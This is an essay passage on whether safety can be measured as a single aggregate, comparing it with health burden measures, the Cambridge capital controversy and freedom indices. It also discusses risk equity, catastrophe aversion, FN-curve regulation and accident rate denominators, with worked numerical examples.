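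Feeling safe can also change how safe people are. Hansson mentions that some drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later. Fear can have the opposite effect. A neighbourhood may have few robberies because its residents are too scared to go out after dark. Its robbery rate will then be low per resident but perhaps high per evening walk. A mayor who looked only at the rate per resident would think the neighbourhood was safe, and might cut the street patrols its residents need.

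Anyone who wants to measure safety must also decide which harms count. Hansson asks what a bridge should be safe against. Engineers are responsible if it collapses, but people also dive from bridges, throw things onto passing boats and commit crimes in the dark spaces underneath. Traditionally, engineers aren't responsible for most of these other dangers. Similarly, ICAO's definition of an aircraft accident excludes injuries that one passenger inflicts on another and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the cabin.

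For a whole society, the boundary can be much wider. Governments have usually understood public safety as protection from violence and similar dangers. The legal scholar Barry Friedman argues that this is too narrow, because safety also requires things like food and housing. Nielsen's suggestions cover much of this range. A new heart drug, for example, does not make a society safer if safety is a low chance of suffering violence, but it may improve safety more than the police do if safety is a low death rate from all causes.

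A wider definition of safety covers more harms, but a very wide one makes safety mean the same as welfare. It would then make little sense to say that a society had too much safety, just as it makes little sense to say that it has too much welfare. People who worry about too much safety need a definition narrow enough that more safety can mean less of other things they want.

### Safe in which surroundings

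Nielsen's remark that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment would be familiar to engineers. ISO/IEC note that a product's hazards can vary a great deal depending on who uses it and where. An employer can train workers and make them wear goggles, which is much harder to arrange in people's homes. Leveson (2020), who draws on 40 years' experience in safety engineering in *Safety III*, has long argued that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their components. Inspecting one valve can't show that a nuclear plant is safe, because a valve in perfect condition can still open at the wrong moment.

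The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim about AI models. A persuasive email written by a model may help a shop advertise or help a criminal steal passwords. The text could be the same in both cases, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish them.

Household chemicals show why adding up separate safety scores doesn't work. Bleach and ammonia-based cleaners are each safe enough to sell, but they give off poisonous gas when mixed. An inspector who tested each product separately would miss this. She would have to test them in pairs, and 50 products make 1,225 pairs.

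Product standards avoid the problem by making assumptions about the surroundings. ISO/IEC ask standards writers to consider how people will use and predictably misuse a product, from manufacture to disposal. This works well for toasters, because most kitchens are alike, but less well for a whole society. There, every object is part of the surroundings of others, so adding a new one can change how safe the existing ones are.

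Adding up the harm that each object causes doesn't work either. Suppose a tired driver with worn tyres skids on an icy road and dies, and that she would have lived if she had slept, changed her tyres or driven on a gritted road. Fatigue, worn tyres and ice each caused her death, so adding up the deaths from each cause counts her three times. It is better to count the people who died, since each died only once. So adding up harm across people can make sense even where adding up safety across objects does not.

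Inspecting objects is still worthwhile. A leaking drum of nerve agent is dangerous almost anywhere, so a regulator can remove it without a theory of the whole society.

A society's safety also depends on its surroundings. A country can become less safe while nothing inside it changes, because a neighbour rearms or a new virus appears abroad. A country on an earthquake fault may have excellent building codes and still lose more people in collapsed buildings than a country on stable ground with no codes. Its people are less safe from collapsing buildings, although its institutions do more to protect them. Nielsen's "supply of safety" is about what institutions contribute, but a death rate also reflects the dangers those institutions face.

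## Comparisons with health, capital and freedom

People have also tried to treat health, capital and freedom as amounts, though each is a mixture of different things. Health economists add deaths to illnesses, other economists have added looms to ships to get a total for capital, and political philosophers ask whether one country is freer overall than another. In each case critics replied that no such total exists. These disputes are older and better worked out than the one about safety, which involves some of the same difficulties but not all of them.

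### Health

Nielsen compares aggregate safety with the units health economists use, meaning QALYs and DALYs. A *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life in full health. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one, so a treatment that gives someone five more years at a quality of 0.8 adds four QALYs. A *DALY*, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy life lost. Health services use QALYs to decide which treatments to buy. DALYs come from a project that began at the World Health Organization in the 1990s to estimate how much ill health each disease, injury and risk factor causes.

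DALYs = (deaths × years of life each person lost) + (people disabled × years disabled × disability weight)

Suppose an explosion kills 10 people who would each have lived another 30 years. It also injures 1,000 people, who are each disabled for a year, with a disability weight of 0.2.

(10 × 30) + (1,000 × 1 × 0.2) = 300 + 200 = 500 DALYs

The disability weight runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Researchers got the early weights by asking panels of health experts to make hypothetical choices between groups of patients, a technique the Office of Health Economics (2002) lists as the "person trade-off". A panel might compare giving 1,000 healthy people one more year of life with curing a larger group of some disability for a year. If the panel judges the two equally good when the larger group has 5,000 people, each cure is worth a fifth of a healthy year, and the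 weight is 0.2. Later editions of the study relied mostly on surveys that described two people and asked the public which was healthier.

The choice of weights can change which of two events counts as worse. Imagine a second explosion that kills 12 people, who also lose 30 years each, and disables 500 for a year. With the same hospital records, the first explosion is worse at a weight of 0.2, by 500 DALYs to 460, but the second is worse at 0.1, by 410 to 400. Early editions also discounted future losses at 3 per cent a year, so 30 lost years counted as about 20, and the first explosion would have come to about 400 DALYs instead of 500. Later editions dropped the discount.

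In *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that such totals don't measure an amount of health. Some of the researchers behind DALYs had written that their weights quantify overall levels of health. Hausman replies that this is impossible, because there is often no answer to which of two people is healthier. For example, if a woman can't walk but feels no pain, and a man walks well but is in pain all day, no fact about health settles how much pain equals how much loss of mobility.

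Hausman likens states of health to bundles of goods. Three loaves and two apples are more than two loaves and one apple. But nobody can say whether three loaves and one apple are *more* than one loaf and three apples, although anyone can say which they would rather have. (The cautious rule for ranking countries likewise leaves some pairs unranked.) So the 500 DALYs measure how bad the damage was, according to the people who supplied the weights, rather than how much health the explosion destroyed. Hausman accepts evaluations of this kind, but he has doubts about the usual way of making them, because economists get the values from people's preferences, and people don't always prefer what would be good for them.

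Defenders of DALYs can point to the later surveys, which asked who was healthier rather than which life people would prefer. Respondents in very different countries gave broadly similar answers. But they may have answered by imagining which condition they would rather have. Even complete agreement on a value doesn't show that the value measures a quantity, just as shoppers' agreement that a tin of caviar is worth more than a loaf of bread doesn't mean there is more caviar than bread.

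John Broome, another philosopher, objected that a condition does not even have a single value for a weight to record, because how bad it is depends on the rest of a person's life. Asthma, he argued, is less bad for someone with a good house, and blindness is less bad for someone with access to the internet. He concluded that researchers should look at what disease does to people's whole well-being.

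Hausman answers with the case of paraplegia. Many people adapt to it and live excellent lives, so by Broome's standard it would hardly count as a burden for them. Most people still consider it a serious disability, and Hausman agrees, because it takes away opportunities whether or not it makes someone unhappy. He also argues that to estimate what a disease does to well-being, health economists would need to forecast economic growth, technology and political stability, which nobody can expect of them. But a minister who learns how many people malaria kills, and at what ages, can see that it is a serious problem without any theory of well-being.

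Broome's point about circumstances still holds despite this reply, but it is a limited objection. A weight can be an average over people in different circumstances, as long as nobody uses it to compare a city full of ramps and lifts with one that has none.

Safety is at least as mixed as health, so Hausman's objection applies to it too. A total of burns, kidnappings and bankruptcies can't measure a quantity of harm that existed before anyone chose the weights. Broome's objection also applies, since a flood that destroys a hundred houses is worse for people who have no savings or insurance. But health ministries compare vaccines with hip operations every year using numbers with the same defects. Health is therefore an encouraging precedent if Nielsen wants a number that helps people choose, rather than one that measures an amount of some substance.

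One difference between health and safety is harder to get around. DALYs count harm that has happened, while safety concerns harm that might happen. Suppose that a town's roads kill 10 people every year, who lose 30 years each, and that the dam above the town has one chance in 1,000 per year of bursting and killing 10,000 people, who would also lose 30 years each. The roads cost 300 DALYs a year. The dam's expected cost is also 300 a year:

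1/1,000 × 10,000 × 30 = 300 DALYs

In almost every year, though, a table of DALYs will show 300 for the roads and zero for the dam. Using expected DALYs corrects this, but somebody has to estimate the one-in-1,000 probability, which hospital records don't contain.

A table of DALYs also leaves out what institutions have achieved. It shows no burden for smallpox, because vaccination wiped out the disease. To credit the vaccinators, one must estimate how many people smallpox would otherwise have killed. Hausman describes the burden of a disease as a similar comparison, between people's actual health and what it would be without the disease. Researchers can make a fair attempt at this for malaria. Measuring the supply of safety in Nielsen's sense would require a comparison with a society that lacked the institutions supplying it, and the engineers who studied American fires could not work out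 how much even fire protection had saved.

### Capital

In 1953, Joan Robinson complained about the units of capital, setting off a dispute that lasted about twenty years. Most economists at Cambridge in England took her side, while economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, led the opposition. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) gives a history of the dispute.

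Students of economics learned to write *Q* = *f*(*L*, *K*), which makes output depend on a quantity of labour and a quantity of capital. Their teachers told them to count labour in hours and then, Robinson wrote, hurried on, hoping that students would "forget to ask in what units K is measured".

Hours are a reasonable unit of labour if workers are much alike. But capital consists of looms, ships and cranes, and adding these by number or weight would be silly, so economists added up their values. Those values depend on the interest rate. A machine that earns $100 a year forever is worth $2,000 when interest is 5 per cent, because $2,000 in the bank would earn the same. When interest is 10 per cent, the machine is worth $1,000, so the measured amount of capital halves even though the machine hasn't changed.

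This isn't a problem if one only wants to know what a country's machines would sell for. But economists also wanted to explain the rate of interest. In the simple version of their theory, interest is the price of using capital, and it falls as capital becomes more plentiful. Piero Sraffa, one of Robinson's allies, pointed out in 1962 that if economists need the interest rate to calculate the amount of capital, they can't use that amount to explain the interest rate.

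Defenders of the theory could still hope to rank methods of production by how much capital they use, with firms moving steadily up the ranking as interest fell. Paul Samuelson of MIT, who had been one of these defenders, described a case in *A Summing Up* (1966) where no such ranking works. It involves two ways of making champagne from labour, time and free grapes:

- Technique A uses 7 units of labour two periods before the champagne is ready.
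- Technique B uses 2 units of labour three periods before, and 6 units one period before.

A producer who pays workers early has to wait for the money to come back, and the wait costs interest. If the rate is *r* per period and a unit of labour costs 1, the total costs are:

A: 7(1 + *r*)²

B: 2(1 + *r*)³ + 6(1 + *r*)

| Interest per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | A |
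| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

At low rates A is cheaper because it needs 7 units of labour and B needs 8. At middling rates B is cheaper because most of its labour comes late. Above 100 per cent, interest on interest makes B's two early units so expensive that A wins again. (If a period lasts ten years, the two turning points are only about 4 and 7 per cent a year.)

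Firms' choices don't show which technique uses more capital. If A does, firms should switch from B to A as interest falls. They do so at 50 per cent, but at 100 per cent they switch from A to B. If B uses more capital, the switch at 100 per cent makes sense but the one at 50 doesn't. The techniques can still be ranked without using prices. Labour waits two periods in A and an average of one and a half in B, so A uses more waiting. But this ranking doesn't predict which technique firms will choose, and economists wanted one that would. Friedrich Hayek, who believed that low interest encourages slower and more roundabout production, had admitted in 1941 that different waiting periods have no common denominator in purely technical terms.

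Samuelson conceded that the simple account of capital and interest "cannot be universally valid". According to Cohen and Harcourt, theorists who wanted rigour then moved to models that treat every loom and crane as a separate good with its own price. These models don't require a total quantity of capital, but economists who adopted them had to give up the claim that more capital always means a lower interest rate.

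Other economists kept using a single total for capital in practical work. Robert Solow used a model with a single all-purpose good to estimate how much of economic growth came from capital and how much from better technology, and defended it as a way to get orders of magnitude. Such models went out of fashion in the 1970s and came back in the 1980s. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What Even Famous Mainstream Economists Miss About the Cambridge Capital Controversies* describes how the argument revived after Thomas Piketty published *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*.

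Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, mocked the critics by comparing them to someone who finds that a car needs five tyres instead of four and decides to travel by aeroplane. Sraffa held that a theory needs exact definitions, so a contradiction in one is a fault in the theory rather than a small error. Both have a point, because Solow's rough estimates can survive a contradiction that would ruin a theory of why capital earns interest. Economists who later looked for cases like Samuelson's in industrial data found few, which supports Solow's estimates more than the theory. But the practical success of the total doesn't show that it corresponds to anything real. Franklin Fisher found in 1971 that a formula with a single *K* can fit the data well even when no true aggregate exists, provided that wages and profits keep constant shares of income. An index of safety might likewise track people's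 experience closely without measuring a real quantity.

Valuing safety by what people will pay for it would lead to Sraffa's circle. If a country's people became twice as rich and were willing to pay twice as much for the same smoke alarms, the value of their fire safety would double, although nobody would be less likely to die in a fire. An economist who wanted to explain the price of safety by its supply would need to measure that supply without using the price.

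Expected deaths avoid this circularity, but they bring back Samuelson's problem if the deaths come at different times. Suppose a government must bury toxic waste. It expects a leak at site A to kill 13 people in 30 years. At site B, it expects the digging to kill 4 people now and a leak to kill 10 in 60 years. The table gives the deaths at each site after discounting, which counts later deaths for less.

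| Discount rate per year | Site A | Site B | Better site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0 | 14.0 | A |
| 1.5% | 8.3 | 8.1 | B |
| 3% | 5.4 | 5.7 | A |

An official who counts all generations equally and one who discounts heavily will both choose site A, while one who discounts moderately will choose B. So the government can't say which site is safer over the whole period until it picks a discount rate. It is free to pick a rate, even zero, but the capital theorists couldn't simply pick an interest rate, because that was what they were trying to explain.

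Robinson came to think that cases like Samuelson's mattered less than another mistake, in which economists compared two economies at rest, one with more capital than the other, and treated the comparison as a history of how an economy grows. She accepted the comparison itself, but not its use as a history. People make this mistake about safety too. A country with strict building codes may have fewer fire deaths than a country with none, but this doesn't show what would happen if the second country adopted the codes. Its builders might ignore them, or build fewer houses and leave more families in old ones.

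### Freedom

Freedom seems even less like a quantity than capital does, but people still call one country freer than another, and the *Human Freedom Index* (Vásquez, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) scores countries on it. Liberal philosophers often want to equalise or maximise freedom. Ian Carter observed in *A measure of freedom* (1999) that they are assuming people can have more or less freedom overall, and that they rarely explain what this means.

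Charles Taylor, in his 1979 essay *What's wrong with negative liberty*, attacked the idea that freedom is just the absence of interference. His best-known example, which *A free society* retells, compares Albania with Britain. Albania, then under communist rule, restricted religion but had few traffic controls, while Britain had freedom of religion and many traffic lights. A traffic light may stop the same driver several times a day, whereas most believers attend worship once a week at most. If we simply count the acts each state prevents, Albania could be the freer country. Taylor thought this was absurd, since religion matters far more to people than getting through a junction without stopping. He concluded that judging how free people are requires judging which of their purposes are important.

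Carter defends the idea of overall freedom without relying on such judgements. In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter (2021) explains that liberals use freedom as a standard separate from well-being or utility. If "more freedom" only meant "more of what is good for people", liberals could drop the word "freedom". He therefore asks what it means for someone to have a greater or smaller "quantity of action" open to her.

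One reply to Taylor is to count combinations of actions instead of single ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes this approach, which Carter and other liberals have used against rival theories of freedom. Suppose a woman has ten independent yes-or-no choices to make this week, including whether to go to church. She has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. A ban on worship removes the half that include church, while a red light that makes her two minutes late removes hardly any.

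But a critic can count driving through the red light on the High Street as an eleventh choice. She then has 2,048 possible weeks, and the law against running the light removes half of them. Laws against running two such lights would reduce her freedom more than the ban on worship does. The result depends on how finely we divide her actions. Carter says that his work on quantities of action led him to this problem of what counts as one action, which counting can't settle.

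Other researchers started from principles that seem hard to reject. The economists Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), proposed three:

- People who have only one option each are equally free, since none of them has a choice.
- Someone with two options is freer than someone with only one of the two.
- Adding the same new option to two people's lists doesn't change which of them is freer.

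Pattanaik and Xu proved that anyone who accepts all three principles must measure freedom by counting options. Under these principles, someone who can travel only by train is exactly as free as someone who can travel only by blue car. If each of them also gets a red car, the third principle implies that they are still equally free, so a choice between a train and a red car offers no more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. Pattanaik and Xu called counting naive and took their proof as a reason to reject one of the three principles, probably the third.

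The natural solution is to count a new option as adding more freedom the more it differs from the existing options. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) shows that this can produce contradictions. Suppose that holidays in Greece can last one, two, three or four weeks, and that how different a new option is depends on its distance from the nearest existing option. Ann can go only for one week and Bob only for four, so they are equally free.

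- Offer both of them three weeks. This is further from Ann's one week than from Bob's four, so Ann is now freer. Then offer both two weeks, which is one week away from the nearest option on either list. Ann stays ahead.
- Start again, and offer both of them two weeks first. This is further from Bob's option, so Bob is now freer. Then offer both three weeks, which is again equally close to both lists. Bob stays ahead.

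In both cases Ann ends up with one, two or three weeks, and Bob with two, three or four. The rule therefore implies that each of them is freer than the other. Van Hees gets a similar contradiction by measuring the distance to the furthest option instead of the nearest.

Amartya Sen instead blamed the original result on the decision to ignore what people want. Van Hees answers that people's preferences affect how valuable their freedom is, but not how much of it they have. Hausman makes the same distinction for health, and keeps only the value. In *Valuing health properly* (2008), he proposes to value a state of health by the range of activities it permits. If health economists do this, they will also have to decide how to compare ranges of options, such as whether a choice between two cars is as wide as a choice between a car and a train.

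### Safe from this, and safe overall

The American legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum argued in 1967 that every claim about freedom has three parts: who is free, from what constraint, and to do what. Similarly, a claim about safety specifies who is safe, from what harm, and in what surroundings. A good car seat may protect a child from a minor crash on the way to school, but it won't protect her from measles at school. People can often check whether someone is safe from one particular hazard. A claim that someone is safe overall covers every hazard at once, so it seems to invite the objection Taylor made to overall freedom.

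His example can be adapted to safety. In one country the secret police kill 100 people a year, and almost nobody owns a bicycle. In another the police kill nobody, but 5,000 people a year sprain a wrist falling off a bicycle. The first country is far safer by a count of incidents, but less safe when the harms are measured in DALYs. If the victims of the police lose 30 years each, their deaths come to 3,000 DALYs. If a sprained wrist lasts a tenth of a year and has a weight of 0.1, the sprains come to 50. Someone who thought sprains ten times as bad would still agree that the first country is less safe. Lost years of life give people a common unit for many harms, but philosophers of freedom have found no comparable unit for the freedoms to worship and to drive.

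Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) cover only deaths and damage to health that doctors can record. Secret police also frighten people they don't kill, and DALYs would miss most of that fear.

Measuring safety by the number of people harmed also avoids the problem of how finely to divide things up. If a ministry instead reported how many hazards it had dealt with, it would be using Pattanaik and Xu's rule and could improve its score by listing red cars and blue cars as separate hazards.

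A different dispute about freedom does carry over to safety. Some philosophers, known as republicans, say that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere. Many liberals reply that the slave is less free only because interference is more likely than it would be if nobody owned him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection to the republican view. Somebody could always stab a person who walks down the street, and if that possibility alone made her unfree to walk there, nobody would be free to do anything.

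If a city is within range of a hostile neighbour's missiles but the neighbour has never fired one, the city has no deaths to report. Liberals would reason that the city is safe to the extent that an attack is unlikely, while republicans would say its people aren't safe as long as their lives depend on the neighbour's goodwill. Nielsen's fear that one deranged person could someday end civilization resembles the republican view, since it concerns what people would be able to do and not only what they have done. Taken strictly, the republican standard is useless for comparing societies, because every society would fail it. Probability allows comparisons, but nobody has a long record of similar neighbours to use in estimating how likely this one is to attack.

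People often don't need the idea of overall safety. Parents buying a car seat, for example, need to know only how it performs in a crash. But a finance minister with one budget for flood walls, vaccines and police has to compare hazards, and she will do so badly if she only counts floods, infections and robberies. She also doesn't know which hazard will come next, so she has a reason to value protection that works against many of them, such as a good ambulance service. Someone who doesn't yet know what she will want to do has a similar reason to value freedom in general. If the minister considered only safety from floods, she would count only a fraction of the ambulance service's benefit.

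## Adding up risks across people and kinds of harm

A finance minister with one budget for many hazards will probably ask how many deaths each safety measure would prevent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich call the expected number of deaths perhaps the most common way to assess risks to society. Expected deaths are easy to add up, but two risks with the same total can differ in ways the minister cares about.

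### Three ways to expect one death

Suppose that 1,000 people live in a village, and that one of these is true of the coming year:

- A: Each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, independently of the others.
- B: One person, whose name everybody knows, will certainly die.
- C: There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everybody dies. Otherwise nobody does.

The expected number of deaths is one in each case. In A, the chance that all 1,000 people survive is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

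| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Chance that nobody dies | 37% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Chance that more than ten die | 1 in 100 million | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the minister looks only at expected deaths, she has no reason to prefer any of the three. If she wants people to face equal risks, A and C tie for best and B is worst. If she wants to avoid catastrophes, B is best, because it can't kill more than one person, and C is worst. If she wants the best chance of a year without deaths, C is best and B is worst.

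Someone who wants to equalize risks and avoid catastrophes can rule out C, which is no fairer than A and far more catastrophic, but still has to choose between A and B.

This choice can be hard even when the expected deaths differ. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only available repairman can fix it, but has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion straight afterwards. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the gas is released. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

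Expected deaths are easiest to defend as a measure of risk where accidents are frequent. If experts expect 300 road deaths a year in a region with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about 100 more people will die each year without the belts, because luck evens out over so many accidents. Hansson points out that luck doesn't even out in a single choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance of 50 deaths and a 1-in-10 chance of one death. A government that makes many such choices can still expect to save lives by choosing the option with fewer expected deaths each time, but other decisions, however many, can't offset a nuclear war.

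### Equal risks and catastrophes

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that the conflict between A and B is general. Bernard and colleagues give a version that assumes people's risks are independent. Any shift of risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one then makes the outcome more catastrophic, provided that expected deaths stay the same and the safer person doesn't become the more exposed one.

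Suppose one miner has a 1/2 chance of dying and another has a 1/4 chance. Their employer rearranges the work so that each has a 3/8 chance. The expected number of deaths stays at 3/4, but the chance that both die rises from 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5 per cent, to 3/8 × 3/8, or 14.1 per cent. The chance that neither dies also rises, from 37.5 to 39.1 per cent.

This happens whatever the numbers. If the miners' risks are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the employer moves an amount *d* from the first to the second, the chance that both die becomes

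(*p*₁ − *d*)(*p*₂ + *d*) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *d*(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − *d*)

The last term is positive as long as the first miner is still at least as exposed as the second.

The proof requires the risks to be independent both before and after the change. Suppose that in B the villagers draw lots to decide who dies. Everyone then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, which is as fair as A, and exactly one person dies, which is no more catastrophic than B. The conflict disappears because the risks are no longer independent. One villager's death guarantees that the others live. Bernard and colleagues prove that when each person's risk is fixed, the least catastrophic arrangement keeps the number of deaths as steady as possible, as the lottery does, and the most catastrophic one bunches the deaths together, as in C.

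Few real hazards resemble the lottery. Hurricanes and industrial accidents tend to kill neighbours together, and new technology can also make people more likely to live or die together. Bernard and colleagues suggest that a better navigation system for cars might make the risks of good and bad drivers more equal, while a bug in its software could make all the cars crash on the same day.

Keeney also concluded that a society that wants equal risks must be willing to gamble with lives. If a government prefers A to B because A is fairer, and judges each situation only by the number of deaths, then it prefers a gamble that might kill nobody or several people to one certain death. Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, replied that this conclusion is invalid because standard utility functions are incompatible with valuing fairness. In the lottery example, one person dies whether the villagers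 draw lots or the government picks a victim, so a government that looks only at the number of deaths must treat the two as equal, even though they differ in fairness. A government that cares about fairness may prefer A to B because it dislikes picking victims, not because it likes gambling.

The same distinction affects how to read a survey by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. It compared the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* people with independent risks of 1/*N* for each of them. Most people's answers suggested an aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equal risks. But if everyone is equally likely to be the unidentified victim, each person's risk is 1/*N* in both cases, so the people who chose the certain death gave up no equality. (Later studies, taken together, have found more evidence against catastrophe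 aversion than for it.)

Keeney came to treat fairness as separate from the number of deaths. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes a fair process from a fair outcome and combines both with loss of life in one formula. Anyone who uses such a formula has to decide how many deaths a fairer process is worth.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey rejects catastrophe aversion. In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), he compares hazards with the same expected deaths and finds it most urgent to remove one that will certainly kill somebody, though nobody knows whom. Independent risks come next, and a hazard that will kill either everyone or no one is the least urgent. So he would rank C as the best of the village's situations, followed by A and then the lottery.

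His method takes each possible outcome and asks what level of well-being, if everybody had it, would be as good as the unequal levels people actually have. It then averages these levels over the possible outcomes. Take two people, and let well-being be 1 for someone who lives and 0 for someone who dies. If one lives and one dies, the average is 0.5, but an evaluator who dislikes inequality might consider this only as good as 0.25 for each. The three hazards then score:

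- One of them certainly dies: 0.25
- Each has an independent 1/2 chance of dying: (1/4 × 1) + (1/2 × 0.25) + (1/4 × 0) = 0.375
- Both die or neither does: (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 0) = 0.5

With these numbers, the first death lowers the score by 0.75 and the second by 0.25, because the second removes an inequality. Many people will find that perverse. Fleurbaey admits it is less intuitive to prefer the all-or-nothing hazard to independent risks, but he calls catastrophe avoidance an illusion. He thinks it appeals to people because they imagine that a catastrophe would also endanger later generations, whereas his calculation is supposed to already include everyone affected.

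Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* gives an example that helps to test this. Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to replace them. Losing one would be tragic, but losing both would be catastrophic for the village. Fleurbaey could reply that the calculation should also include patients who die for lack of a doctor. Counting them may make losing both doctors much more than twice as bad as losing one, without any special aversion to catastrophe. This reply works less well for C, because nobody would be left to suffer the consequences. People who think that the end of a community, or of humanity, is worse than the sum of its deaths will still object.

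Even someone who knows each person's risk and the chance of every possible number of deaths may not know who would die together. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) gives the example of a factory with five workers, where each of four shifts has a 1-in-8 chance of an accident that kills everyone present. Under one rota, the first worker is alone for two shifts. Under another, she shares both shifts with the fourth and fifth workers, while the second and third each work a shift alone. Each person's risk is the same under both rotas, and so are the chances of one death and of three. Gajdos and colleagues think society might still care who dies with whom, partly because death may be easier to face in company. There can also be a more practical reason. If the first and fourth workers are a child's parents, only the second rota could orphan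 the child in a single accident.

### Limits on large accidents

Regulators can guard against situations like B by limiting the risk to any one person. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, relates such limits to an average person's life expectancy. An extra one-in-a-million chance of dying each year shortens it by about a day, and an extra one-in-a-thousand chance shortens it by more than three years.

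A limit on individual risk does nothing about C, because nobody's risk in C is high. Regulators use *FN curves* to limit large accidents. An FN curve shows, for each *N*, how many accidents per year kill *N* or more people. Suppose an industrial site has 0.01 one-death accidents a year and 0.0001 100-death accidents a year.

| *N* | Accidents per year that kill *N* or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 |
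| 2 to 100 | 0.0001 |
| 101 or more | 0 |

The site's expected deaths per year are

(0.01 × 1) + (0.0001 × 100) = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02

Half of the expected deaths come from accidents that happen once in 10,000 years. A site with only one-death accidents, at 0.02 a year, would have the same expected deaths but a very different curve.

The regulator draws a line on the same graph and rejects any site whose curve rises above it at any point. A common line limits the frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people to a constant divided by *N*, so accidents that kill ten or more are allowed a tenth as often as accidents that kill one or more.

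Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The unreasonable ones arise because only the worst point on the curve counts. Suppose the limit is 1/*N*. (Real limits are far stricter, but the arithmetic is the same.) A site with 0.11 ten-death accidents a year fails, because the limit at ten is 0.1. Its expected deaths are 1.1 a year. Another site's curve follows the limit exactly from one death to 1,000 and then stops, so it passes. Adding up a curve's heights at every *N* gives the expected deaths, which for this site are

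1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

So the regulator would reject the first site and accept one that kills almost seven times as many people.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with two systems. One has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and the other has 0.01 a year that each kill 100. Each only just meets a limit of 1/*N* a year on accidents that kill *N* or more people. If the regulator treats them as one system and doubles the limit to 2/*N*, the combined system should also only just pass. But it has 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.01 that kill 100 or more, against a limit of 0.02, so it reaches at most 55 per cent of the limit. Even if both systems had accidents one and a half times as often, so that each failed separately, they would pass together. If the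 regulator kept the limit at 1/*N* for the combined system, the original pair would fail, since 0.11 is more than 0.1.

A regulator who inspects similar plants one at a time may seldom run into this problem, but anyone judging a whole country will, because a country contains thousands of such systems that can be grouped in many ways.

Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise the average harm from accidents, a measure that adds up consistently and can still give large accidents extra weight. If 100 deaths at once count as much as 200 separate deaths, the site with 0.02 expected deaths scores 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, and two such sites score 0.06 whether or not they belong to the same company. The government then has to say openly how much worse it thinks a large accident is. Setting an FN line involves the same decision, because the slope of the line already gives more weight to some sizes of accident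 than others. Neither method takes account of who bears the risk, so a separate limit for individuals is still useful.

### Deaths per kilometre, per hour or per person

Comparing two periods or two countries also requires a denominator. Suppose deaths per billion kilometres travelled fall from 10 to 6 while travel doubles from 100 to 200 billion kilometres a year and the population grows from 50 to 55 million.

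| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per billion km | 10 | 6 | −40% |
| Deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Deaths per million people | 20 | 21.8 | +9% |

An engineer can truthfully say that travel has become safer while a doctor truthfully says that it kills more people, because they are using different measures. The figures for American house fires diverged in the same way.

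Which of these measures is right depends on what it is used for. Someone deciding whether to make a particular journey needs the risk per kilometre, while a hospital planning its emergency ward needs the number of casualties. Deaths per person best approximate a resident's chance of dying in traffic, but a government that wanted only to lower them could ban most journeys.

The choice of unit can also change which activity looks more dangerous. Suppose cycling kills 20 people per billion kilometres and driving kills 5, which makes cycling four times as dangerous per kilometre. If cyclists average 15 kilometres an hour and drivers 60, both activities kill 0.3 people per million hours. A commuter with a fixed distance to cover should compare deaths per kilometre, but someone deciding how to spend a free afternoon might prefer to compare deaths per hour.

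Combining the risks of different activities can reverse a trend. In a hypothetical country, people travel 100 billion kilometres a year, 10 billion by motorcycle and 90 billion by car. Motorcycles kill 100 people per billion kilometres and cars kill 5, for a total of 1,450 deaths. Ten years later the rates have fallen to 90 and 4, but people now travel 30 billion kilometres by motorcycle and 70 billion by car, and the total is 2,980 deaths. About twice as many people die, although both vehicles are safer and total travel hasn't changed, because many people have switched from cars to motorcycles. This increase would be missed in a report that gave only the death rate for each vehicle.

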